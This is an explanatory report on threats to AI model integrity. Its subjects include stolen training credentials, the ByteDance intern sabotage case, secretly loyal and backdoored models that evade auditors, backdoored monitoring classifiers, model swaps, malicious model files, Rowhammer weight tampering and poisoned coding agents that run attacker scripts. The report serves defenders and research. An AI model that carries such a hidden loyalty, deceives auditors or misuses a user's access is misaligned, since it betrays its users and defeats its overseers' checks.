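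Attackers can still use stolen credentials after the malicious version is deleted, so LiteLLM told users to replace every credential that an affected machine could reach, and did the same across its own systems. AI developers can limit the damage from a future theft by using separate keys for calling models and for writing to datasets and weights, and by keeping the write keys off any machine that does not need them.

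## Intruders and insiders in the training environment

A stolen credential can do the most damage to a model if it gives access to the systems where a company trains and stores its models. The engineers who work on these systems need broad access. An intruder who takes over one engineer's account gets the same access, and an employee who turns against the company already has it.

### Notebooks, computing accounts, data stores and registries

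Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes how IBM X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to attack their own systems, gets into training environments. Engineers usually work in notebooks, which are web pages that combine code with its results and sometimes contain passwords for other services. The training code comes from a shared repository and runs on rented cloud computers, which often hold credentials for fetching data and saving results. The finished weights go into a data store. A model registry tracks the versions and usually lists the best ones, which helps an attacker choose which model to steal or replace.

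An engineer's account often has permission to both copy and alter the company's models, because improving a model requires downloading the old version and uploading the new one. Anyone who takes over the account gains both permissions.

In two of Hawkins's demonstrations on SageMaker, Amazon's service for training models, replacing a model required only slightly more access than stealing one. The testers needed read-only access to the registry and the storage behind it to steal a model. To replace one, they also needed permission to write to the storage, but not to the registry. Restricting changes to the registry therefore does not protect a company's models if many accounts can write to the storage.

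### What IBM's testers reached

Hawkins describes seven attacks that the team has carried out for clients:

| Starting access | Weak point | What it yielded |
|---|---|---|
| A phished employee, then a data scientist's workstation | A readable password in a notebook | Entry to a server running MLflow, a program that tracks training runs and models |
| The MLflow password | The account could download models | Copies of the models |
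| A phished employee, then a code-repository token found on a shared drive | The training system ran altered code from the repository | Control of a SageMaker machine |
| Amazon keys exposed in a public GitHub account, with administrative rights over SageMaker | The keys could change a notebook's start-up settings | Full control of the notebook's machine |
| Amazon keys exposed in a public GitLab account, with read-only rights | The keys could read model storage | Copies of the models |
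| Amazon keys that could also write to storage | The keys could overwrite a model file | Control of the server running the model |
| A data scientist tricked into approving a login to Azure ML, Microsoft's training service | The account could overwrite a model file | Control of the server running the model |

The testers could often use one weakness to find another. On the SageMaker machines, for example, they could look for credentials to other systems, such as the MLflow server or the company's main data stores, and sometimes for training data.

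Hawkins calls the last two attacks model poisoning, but the testers only replaced a model's file with one that ran their own program when a server loaded it. They did not change what the model had learned. The attacks show that an intruder with these permissions can replace a company's model file. Hawkins notes that such an intruder could also embed harmful behaviour in the model, but the testers did not try this, so the attacks do not show whether the owner would notice such a change.

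All seven attacks start with a valid credential or a way of getting one, and Hawkins does not report how many attempts failed. The attacks are good evidence of what an attacker can do with a stolen credential, but not of how often attackers succeed.

### Controls for the training environment

Hawkins recommends giving people who work on training systems the same protection as database administrators. They should have separate accounts for this work, and their access tokens should expire. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would hinder someone who has only a stolen password. It may not stop the Azure ML attack, in which the victim approves the attacker's login.

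Several of the controls limit what an intruder can reach from one compromised system. Notebooks should fetch passwords from an encrypted store and run with as few permissions as possible. Companies should shut down unused cloud machines, restrict which people and network addresses can reach model storage, and delete models they no longer need.

Companies should also log access to model storage. Hawkins provides searches that flag an account that lists a company's SageMaker models, downloads one and uploads a replacement within 24 hours. The searches found the team's own attacks. But an engineer updating a model might take the same steps in the same order, and Hawkins does not say how many false alarms to expect. Checking whether the model's files still match the approved version would help distinguish an attack from a legitimate update.

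### The ByteDance intern

Passwords and login checks are much less useful against insiders who have authorized access. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with AI model training (Fortune, 2024). The intern, Tian Keyu, worked on the research side of the company's commercial technology team. Chinese media call the case a "poisoning", a label that Tian rejects.

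ByteDance gave its fullest account in an internal notice on 5 November 2024, which the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技 describes in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). According to TechNode (2024), the company said the interference did not affect its official projects or other business. It also said the rumours that more than 8,000 graphics processors were involved and that losses exceeded $10 million were greatly exaggerated.

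Tian gave his own version in a podcast in October 2026, which 杨 (2026) quotes in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*. Former colleagues then circulated a detailed rebuttal. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compares the two. The accounts agree that Tian interfered with other people's work, but on little else:

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About ten days | Four months |
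| Method | Writing and altering code to attack training runs | Using a program written by GPT to stall or stop another intern's work, about five times | Repeatedly altering training code |
| Motive | Unhappy with how the team shared its resources | Stopping an intern who was shutting down other people's programs | Dispute Tian's explanation |
| Work affected | Internal research | Only the targeted intern's experiments | A small research project, then Goku, a larger video-generation project |

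The colleagues' account, if accurate, is the most useful to a defender. They say training runs kept failing between May and July 2024, but only on some machines and not every time. The team could not tell whether the cause was the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. On 30 July, someone happened to notice altered data-loading code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used it. The colleagues also say he had been attending the meetings held to find the fault.

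Three of the former colleagues signed the document by name. 凤凰网科技 checked their public profiles and found that all three had been interns at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on Goku. They were therefore in a position to know what happened, but their backgrounds do not confirm each allegation. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compared the colleagues' account with Tian's and the company's and found that many points were still in doubt.

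The colleagues also allege something resembling a model swap. They say that Tian gave the team an internal demonstration of a model he was training, but that the system was really running PixArt, an existing open model, and that they discovered this only afterwards. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when the comparison was published.

ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. Such a large claim against an intern is unusual in China, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). The court rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology, but ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that he also had to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？*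 (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages are a separate sum. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was pending in mid-October 2026.

No account alleges that Tian trained a model to behave in a particular way, or that a damaged model reached customers. The incident is therefore good evidence that an insider can disrupt training, but not that an insider has planted a backdoor. The colleagues' account suggests that sabotage can be mistaken for ordinary technical problems for months if nobody compares the running code with the approved version.

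### Employees and executives

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign governments the most likely to attack the integrity of leading AI models, and insiders moderately likely to do so. The groups overlap, since a government can recruit an employee. Junior engineers may be well placed to do damage because they handle the data, code and weights directly. Executives can override security rules, give a business reason for unusual access and influence any review of their own conduct.

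Banerjee and Aarne expect the threat of prosecution to deter some insiders, but they note that US computer-crime law is largely untested against employees who misuse authorized access. The ByteDance case is not strong evidence of deterrence, because it has so far produced a modest award in a civil court, and Tian has since raised nearly $30 million for a new AI company. A case involving espionage or a deployed model could end very differently.

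Rules that require two people to approve a change work better against a single employee than against an executive who can waive them. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters between teams, so that no one person understands all of them. They acknowledge that this slows work and leaves a few senior people with unusually complete knowledge.

### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalties

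Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse, for example by reducing its intelligence or making it slower to run. Developers can often detect this with ordinary performance tests. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. It can be a consistent political bias, a backdoor or, in the most serious case, a secret loyalty. Tian's interference is closer to sabotage, although Banerjee and Aarne treat attacks that merely slow down training as a separate problem.

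*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an orientation that someone deliberately gives a model to advance a specific actor's interests, without disclosing it to the model's users or auditors. That actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or one of the developer's own executives.

The agenda describes secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. At the narrow end, the model acts only when a particular trigger appears, and at the broad end it looks for opportunities in every conversation. Action breadth is the range of things the model may do, from one fixed action, such as inserting a particular flaw into software, to whatever it judges would help its principal. A conventional backdoor that favours someone is narrow on both dimensions. The most worrying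 case is broad on both, because testers have no single trigger or action to look for.

A behavior counts as a secret loyalty only if someone intended it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, though one might look similar to outside observers.

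Broad backdoors are also harder to hide. In a blog post of his own, Banerjee doubts that a backdoor that activates on all American code, like the one in his and Aarne's fictional scenario, would stay hidden through pre-release testing. A backdoor that needs an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only the places where the phrase appears. A loyal model with good enough judgement might avoid this trade-off by acting only when it was safe.

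*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that these attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. In the worst case, a secretly loyal model that did most of a company's research could give its successors the same loyalty. The note also considers a weaker attack, in which a password removes a model's safety restrictions. An insider could then use the unrestricted model to help plant a secret loyalty in a later one.

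### Three levels of security

Forethought sets out three levels of protection, which it calls Plans A, B and C. The company audits its finished models at every level, but the other protections differ:

| Level | Protection besides audits | What an attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Tamper-proof records of all training data, and protection against model swaps | Get poison into the recorded data without anyone recognising it, and have the resulting model pass its audit |
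| Plan B | Protection against model swaps | Add poison that nobody records, and have the resulting model pass its audit |
| Plan C | None | Replace the approved model after its audit |

Under Plan A, the company can filter the data before training and examine it again later if the model behaves suspiciously. Banerjee suggests running the whole recorded dataset through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would take a lot of computing power, and the company might need to know what behaviour to look for.

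An attacker could still hide poison in data that looks harmless. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait generates unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on that text picks up the trait. This works only if both models come from the same base model, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each piece of synthetic data. They also describe inductive backdoors, in which a model infers both the trigger and the bad behaviour from examples that contain neither. Running the dataset through the model again could miss such a backdoor, because the trigger would not be in the data.

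Filters would also have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 surviving documents were enough, an attacker would need to submit about 250,000, or 0.00029% of the training data. The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested in far smaller models, so a more complex attack may need many more documents. Real filters also discard some good data, and stricter ones would discard more.

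Forethought adds that an attacker who can repeatedly test poison against the company's filters may have a strong advantage. An intruder who steals the filters could do this, so keeping them confidential also protects the model's integrity.

Under Plan B, there is no complete record of the training data. If an attacker can write to that data, the poison may never pass through a filter, and auditors can't search the poisoned data afterwards for clues. They have only the model to examine, and may have to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. One idea in the note is for the company to plant several backdoors of its own and then train them out, which might also remove the attacker's, though this needs research. Forethought expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run and would use it only while a company builds Plan A.

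Under Plan C, the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the company's training data. They can fine-tune a copy of a model to be loyal and replace the approved model with it, or change the standing instructions that the approved model receives. Even if the company has audited its own model thoroughly, customers would be using a different one. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies are at this level today, though it offers no evidence about particular companies.

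IBM's tests make part of this scenario more credible because they show that intruders can replace stored models through ordinary cloud accounts. The same method might not work at a leading AI company, which may require more approvals before it deploys a model. The attacker would also need a substitute good enough that users would not notice the change.

### Data poisoning or a model swap

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main way to compromise a model, but they also worry about model swaps. Forethought argues that under Plan C, a swap is probably the easiest way to deploy a secretly loyal model.

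The disagreement is partly about who the attacker is. Outsiders can publish poisoned web pages, but they cannot swap a company's model for their own. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether poisoned pretraining data could produce a sophisticated loyalty. Poisoning post-training data gives an attacker more control but, like a swap, usually requires inside access. Someone with that access might prefer a swap because they could train and test the substitute elsewhere.

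There is also little evidence that outsiders have succeeded on a large scale. Banerjee examined the best-known suspected campaign, Russia's Pravda network of about 150 websites, which has published millions of articles aimed at AI crawlers. He found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed a model. A preliminary study found disinformation in only 5% of chatbot answers, and the few references to Pravda sites appeared mainly in answers on subjects with little reliable coverage. Chatbots can find such pages by searching the web, without having trained on them.

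Banerjee's view in his own post is closer to Forethought's. He writes that a swap "sidesteps every data-level defense entirely", and would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped checks that could reveal tampering with weights. The remaining difference is largely about timing. Until a company verifies which weights are in use, a swap is the easier attack for an insider, and careful work on training data would not prevent it. Once the company can rule out a swap, poisoning becomes the more important problem because it is much harder to detect.

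Forethought would still give only about 5% of new research effort to Plan C, compared with 55% to Plan B and 40% to Plan A, even though it calls Plan C the riskiest of the three. The share is small because Forethought thinks preventing swaps is a job for conventional security and machine-learning research cannot do it, not because it thinks swaps are unlikely.

Banerjee and Aarne say a company should regularly compare the weights in use with those it approved, require several people to authorise each new model, and log their decisions. The comparison is simplest after training ends, because until then the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. A company that lacks these measures should adopt them first, since they use known methods and stop an attack that could make its other precautions irrelevant.

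### How far researchers have demonstrated secret loyalties

The strongest reason for doubt is that the most dangerous kind of secret loyalty goes well beyond anything in the cited experiments. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in early 2026 that models lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme for someone else, though they expected this to change soon. Models have improved considerably since then, so this assessment may be out of date. But greater ability doesn't mean that an attacker could reliably instil a loyalty. Banerjee says the threat assumes that training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition and that other people would struggle to prove it was there. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain about them.

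*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a 2026 experiment in which Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models to secretly favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who had a realistic amount of information and could only question the models failed to distinguish them from normal ones. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. This is a reason to doubt Forethought's January 2026 suggestion that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. However, the loyalties were narrow, and auditors who can inspect a model's internal workings may do better.

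In a second experiment summarised in the agenda, Bowers and colleagues (2026) found that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful requests, a type of system that companies use to monitor models. The classifier otherwise worked nearly as well as before, so testing could miss the change. The experiment did not involve giving a model a secret loyalty, but it is relevant because Banerjee and Aarne propose monitoring as a safeguard when a company cannot be sure its model is clean. Someone who can alter the training process might compromise the monitor too. The agenda suggests that defenders may need monitors from an independent source.

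The agenda leaves open whether current methods can produce a model that chooses for itself when and how to help its principal. Forethought accepts that catastrophic attacks require more capable AI than existed when it published its note. It argues that research should start now because defences take time to develop and test, and because the results may show which security measures companies should build first. For example, if defenders need a complete record of the training data, a company can't create one after it has trained the model.

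The difficulty of storing such records is another reason to start early. A full history of a training run could include the weights before and after every update and the data used for it. Banerjee and Aarne expect storing all of this to be a major bottleneck, and say a practical system will need more research.

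## Changing a finished model through its files, its surrounding code or memory faults

Even a complete record of a training run doesn't cover changes made to the model after training ends. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour without touching the training data, by hiding a program in the model's file, altering the code that runs around the model, or causing errors in the memory that holds its weights. A checksum of the official weight file may reveal none of these changes.

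| Method | Access the attacker needs | Is confidentiality also at risk? | Seen outside the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hidden in a model file | A way to get the victim to load the file | Yes, the code can read whatever the victim's account can read | Yes |
| Altered code around the model | Control of a script, package or settings file that the victim uses | Yes, this code often handles users' prompts and replies | Not the two attacks described below, though malicious packages are common |
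| Memory faults (Rowhammer) | A program running on the same machine or graphics processor | Yes, on some graphics processors | No known attack on a model |

### Model files that run code

Many developers have shared models as Pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and a Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call Python functions, which lets programmers save almost any object but also lets an attacker include a call to malicious code. That code runs as soon as the victim loads the file, and the model itself may still work normally.

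Keras, a library for building models, has a similar weakness in its Lambda layers, which let a developer put a custom Python function inside a model. The saved file has to include the function's code, and loading the file can run that code.

Attackers have uploaded malicious Pickle files to public sites. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. The site added protections, but in early 2025 researchers were still finding models that exploited the same weakness. These are counts of uploads, so they don't measure how many people loaded the models. IBM's testers used the same general method to take control of a client's server.

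The most direct defence is a file format that holds only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, so the file contains no code for the loading program to run. Safetensors, developed by Hugging Face, is a widely used example. Some libraries also offer a safe loading mode that refuses to run code from a file. Keras introduced one, but Smith and Ingram warn that it did not fully protect users because Keras still used vulnerable code to load models saved by older versions.

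A restricted format does not make the weights trustworthy. A backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, so such a file can store a poisoned model as easily as a clean one. The format's restrictions also do not apply to any separate Python code that comes with the model.

Smith and Ingram therefore also recommend checking a model's checksum or digital signature and testing it in an isolated environment before connecting it to other systems. Isolation limits the damage if the file contains malicious code, provided the test machine holds no valuable data or credentials.

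### Altered code around unchanged weights

In most applications, a program called a wrapper sits between the user and the model. It adds instructions to the user's message, reads settings from a configuration file and may edit the model's reply before the user sees it. Anyone who can change the wrapper can therefore change what users read, regardless of what the model wrote.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) splits such a change between two files. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, the configuration file contains matching values, and the wrapper alters replies only when the marker and values match. This makes the change harder to spot when inspecting each file separately. In the paper's scenario, a malicious developer takes a clean model, adds the two altered files and uploads the package to a public site.

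Despite its name, conjunctive poisoning does not corrupt anything the model has learned. A correct weight checksum does not reveal the attack because it covers only the weight file, which the attacker has not changed.

The researchers tested 15 language and vision-language models, including some they could access only through a supplier's interface. The hidden condition worked every time, as expected, because it is ordinary program logic that does not depend on the model. In the five models that the paper examines most closely, the altered text appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. Scores on six of seven benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points, too little to reveal the attack. The seventh benchmark compared image captions word for word, and its score fell from 1.00 to 0.89 because the added text counted as part of the caption.

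The alterations were harmless. Adding a banner or disclaimer, or emphasising part of the text, worked every time. Reordering recommendations worked in 17% of cases and reordering sources in 0.5%, mainly because few replies contained a suitable list.

Scanning the files or filtering suspicious text reduced the attack's visible success rate to between 68% and 80%. Signing the weights but not the wrapper appeared to reduce it to between 75% and 82%. This is odd, because signing one file should not affect what another file does. The paper attributes variation in these figures to formatting, parsing and filtering of the replies, so they are a poor measure of how well each defence works.

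Signing the whole package, including the wrapper and configuration file, would block the attack because any altered file would fail the check. Arif and colleagues also propose a program that compares the wrapper with a trusted version before running it and logs the result. Neither defence helps if the trusted version is malicious.

The attack is also harder to carry out than one would expect from its success rates. It needs a secret key in the settings of the running system, which is hard to arrange for someone who can only publish files. A malicious wrapper that needed no key would be simpler, but other people could then trigger it or work out how it behaved.

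*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) altered a different part of the surrounding code. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. With some common settings, the starting noise and the user's prompt determine the result. The researchers replaced the function that generates the noise with their own version, which always returned noise they had chosen. An attacker could make this change through a malicious package, similar to the compromised LiteLLM releases, or an altered container image.

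Three versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced the attacker's chosen picture exactly when the user typed a prompt the attacker had anticipated. The attack had much less control over other prompts, for which the similarity to the chosen picture was between 0.22 and 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for ordinary random noise.

Comparing the installed software with trusted copies could reveal the altered function, although You et al. call the attack inherently undetectable. Their claim holds at most for checks on the weights, prompts and pictures. They propose a hardware device that draws random numbers from quantum processes, which stopped the attack in their tests. Much of the benefit probably came from bypassing the altered function, so an ordinary random-number generator from a trusted source might have worked too.

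### How one flipped bit changes a weight

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose or gain charge before the memory's regular refresh can restore them. A 0 can become a 1, or the reverse. Researchers discovered the effect in ordinary computers more than a decade ago. The program does not need permission to change the affected data, so the attack gets around the controls that keep one program out of another's memory.

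The effect on a model depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number usually has one sign bit, *s*, five exponent bits that encode a whole number, *e*, and ten fraction bits that encode another, *f*. Its value is:

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, or 14, and the fraction is zero, so the value is 2^(14 − 15). Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 gives 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2^(30 − 15), or 32,768. Changing the lowest fraction bit instead would give about 0.5005.

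Most weights lie between −1 and 1, where the highest exponent bit is 0, so flipping that bit usually makes the weight 65,536 times larger. A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so one enormous weight can swamp all the others.

### GPUHammer: damaging a model's accuracy

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), but until recently Rowhammer research concentrated on the main memory of ordinary computers. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The card was NVIDIA's RTX A6000, which has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory and is made for workstations, though some cloud companies also rent it out. The attack produced eight bit flips in the four sections of memory tested.

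The attack assumes that the attacker and victim take turns using the same GPU, that their data is in the same section of memory, and that error-correcting memory, which can repair a single flipped bit, is switched off. The victim's software also has to use a memory manager that quickly reuses freed space, because the attacker needs the victim's weights to be stored in a vulnerable cell.

The researchers tested five image classifiers with 16-bit weights and initial accuracies of 57% to 80%. In the most damaging of 50 attempts on each model, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight reduced accuracy to 0.12% or less, about what guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would achieve. The 50 attempts took around half an hour, but eight were enough on average to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

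Only two of the four flips they tried on the models had this effect. The other two landed in fraction bits and changed almost nothing. None of the flips could reach the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. The team also found no flips on an A100, a server GPU with a different kind of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

GPUHammer changes a model's weights, but this sabotages the model rather than adding a backdoor. An owner would quickly notice that the model had stopped working, even if the cause was hard to find. The experiment did not steal data.

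### OneFlip: planting a backdoor

A backdoor needs a smaller change, because the model has to keep working normally. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) were the first to use Rowhammer to backdoor a model on real hardware, in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, but their method needed several bit flips. The OneFlip attack, introduced by Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, needs only one.

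OneFlip starts with a possible bit flip and designs a trigger to suit it, whereas earlier attacks started with a trigger and searched for bits that would make the model respond to it. In the paper's example, the flip doubles a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. This has little effect on ordinary pictures because the weight's input is only around 0.1. The trigger is a faint pattern that raises the input to 10, so the weight adds 15 to the score of the attacker's chosen category, which then exceeds the other categories' scores.

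The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights, a small set of ordinary pictures and a program running on the victim's machine. The researchers used one computer with DDR3 memory and another with the newer DDR4. They tested image classifiers with 32-bit weights on four datasets, including one of traffic signs. The backdoor succeeded on an average of 99.6% of pictures with the trigger and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.06 percentage points. Without the bit flip in the weight, the trigger succeeded at most 14% of the time.

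*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried OneFlip on three DDR4 memory modules and got less consistent results. Hammering usually flips other bits besides the intended one, and the affected cells differ between modules. The attack worked well on the module with the fewest vulnerable cells. On the other two, its success rate against a small classifier was 83% and 67%, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 90% to 78% and 64%. Some of the difference may have come from the trigger, because *ROBBIN* used the same trigger size and position for every attack it compared.

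Their own method, ROBBIN, takes the unintended flips into account. It succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules and kept ordinary accuracy above 83%. But on one module, the trigger made even an unaltered model choose the attacker's category 49% of the time with 32-bit weights and 62% with 8-bit weights, compared with 90% and 95% after the flips. ROBBIN is therefore more consistent than OneFlip across modules, but less of its success comes from the change to the weights.

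The flips affect only the copy of the model in memory, so reloading the clean file from disk removes the backdoor. An auditor who reloads the model before inspecting it would destroy the evidence. Li and colleagues point out that a flip during the final stage of training could become permanent, because the developer would then save the altered weights.

Checking the copy in memory can catch a change, but frequent checks use processing power, and an attack can happen between checks. Retraining cut OneFlip's average success to between 1% and 13%, but an attacker who adapted could still find a combination that worked about 99% of the time.

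Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low because many companies keep their weights secret and an attacker may struggle to get a program onto the right machine. Secrecy does not protect published models, but for private ones, keeping the weights confidential also helps protect their integrity. Johnivan (2025) reported in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* that nobody had yet seen OneFlip used in a real attack.

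### GPU attacks in 2026

Work in 2026 showed that GPU Rowhammer can also threaten confidentiality. A GPU keeps page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory and so determine what the program can reach. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to corrupt these tables on an A6000, again with error correction off. An ordinary program could then read and change all of the GPU's memory.

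The team used this access to copy weights from a running language-model server. They also recovered private encryption keys from 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. Someone with this access can choose exactly what to read or change, whereas GPUHammer depended on where a few bit flips landed.

With the same access, they also damaged models without changing any weights, by altering one instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The failure would be obvious, but even checking the weights in memory would not reveal the cause.

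GPUBreach could also take full control of the host computer. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, it was the third such GPU attack to appear in a short period, after GDDRHammer and GeForge, and the only one of the three that worked with the IOMMU enabled. The IOMMU is a hardware protection that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach. GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card.

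These early attacks produced few flips compared with attacks on ordinary memory. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, greatly increased the number by hammering the most important rows harder. The table gives their comparison for the A6000 with error correction off:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

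The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times more flips comes from comparing GPUThor on the A5000, a more vulnerable card, with GPUHammer on the A6000. On the same card, GPUThor produced about 7,200 times as many flips as GPUHammer and 150 times as many as GDDRHammer. The increase cut the time needed to take over an A6000 from about 22 hours with GPUHammer's method to about a minute.

### Error-correcting memory and separation of tenants

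NVIDIA mainly recommends switching on error-correcting code (ECC) memory to defend against GPU Rowhammer. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware correct one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. It can fail when three bits flip in the same block, because the hardware may treat them as a single error and "correct" the wrong bit. On the A6000, ECC uses about 6% of the memory and slows AI workloads by 3% to 10%. Some cloud companies leave it off by default.

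ECC would have stopped the bit flips used in GPUHammer and GPUBreach, but GPUThor showed that it is not a complete defence. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that the A6000 detected but could not correct, and one that it miscorrected without reporting an error. Each detected error crashed everything running on the GPU. The attack could cause about one crash an hour, so it also threatens availability.

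The researchers also gained full control of the host computer with ECC on. The miscorrected error allowed this even with the IOMMU enabled. With the IOMMU disabled, they could also use some of the detected errors, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before shutting down. Preparation took about four days, compared with about a minute for the whole attack when ECC was off. ECC is still worth using because it blocks weaker attacks and gives administrators more time to notice a stronger one. A sudden rise in corrected errors is one warning sign, although the error counts are not fully reliable.

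Separating customers who share a machine protects against an attacker who rents time on the victim's GPU. A cloud company can give each customer a whole GPU or use NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides a card's memory among customers. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar expected the feature to block GPUHammer because the attacker's and victim's data would no longer share a section of memory. The GPUBreach team listed the feature's effect on their own attack as unknown.

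Separating GPU customers does not help when the malicious program runs inside the victim's own system. GPUBreach and GPUThor used an ordinary program to take control of a computer, and neither needed a second customer on the GPU. Companies therefore also need to control what software runs on these machines, including code that arrives with a model.

For ordinary memory, Roy and colleagues suggest finding the vulnerable areas in advance and keeping model weights out of them. This reduced ROBBIN's success to what the trigger achieved alone. The amount of memory this makes unavailable for weights depends on the module, because between 7% and 61% of the memory areas they tested were vulnerable. For badly affected modules, they suggest excluding only the worst areas, but they have not tested this against an attacker who adapts.

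A more lasting defence is memory that counts how often a program accesses each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. This requires new hardware, so it will not protect cards already in use. GPUThor produced no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards that the team tested, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type in server GPUs such as the A100. These results are encouraging for companies that run large models on server hardware, but they do not show that the cards are immune, because the A6000 also seemed far less vulnerable in 2025, when GPUHammer could produce only eight flips.

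## Poisoned coding agents that misuse their access

An attacker must get a program running on the machine that holds a model's weights before changing them with Rowhammer. A coding agent already runs on its user's machine, and runs other programs as part of its job. If someone has poisoned its model, a behaviour learned in training can start a conventional breach, using files and credentials that the user gave the agent.

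### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. In a coding agent, a surrounding program searches that text for requests in a set format, such as to open a file, run a command or contact a service. The program carries out each request, often with the programmer's permissions, and returns the result to the model, which writes its next request. This can happen many times before the agent reports that it has finished.

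A simple chatbot has no such program and can only show its reply to the user. If a poisoned chatbot writes a harmful command, the command has no effect unless the user runs it, whereas an agent's software may run it immediately. A chatbot can still mislead people, recommend unsafe code or reproduce training records, but it cannot open a file that nobody has given it.

In the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues, agents learned to download and run a script that the attacker can rewrite at any time. The poisoning therefore fixes only the first step of the attack, and the attacker can choose the rest after the agent is in use. The more successful trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a victim's own request, so the attacker would not need to plant anything for the agent to read.

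Hu and colleagues counted the commands their agents wrote. 凤凰网's *新研究发现AI模型规模越大越易被预训练数据投毒，干净数据后训练难清除后门* (2026) cautions that this does not measure how often a script actually ran. The difference may be small on an unprotected machine, since an AI judge found that 98.5% of the commands written in response to the ordinary trigger would have worked.

### Insecure code offered to a developer

A poisoned model can do harm within its assigned task by writing a flaw into the code it was asked for. The flaw does harm only if a developer accepts the code. A chatbot could also insert a flaw, but an agent edits the project's files directly, so the developer may look less closely at each line.

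In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to fix security bugs. When the code came from one chosen project, the models also added a harmless line that printed a message. Most training runs used 2,500 examples, about a third of them poisoned. Each run took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one GPU and cost about $30.

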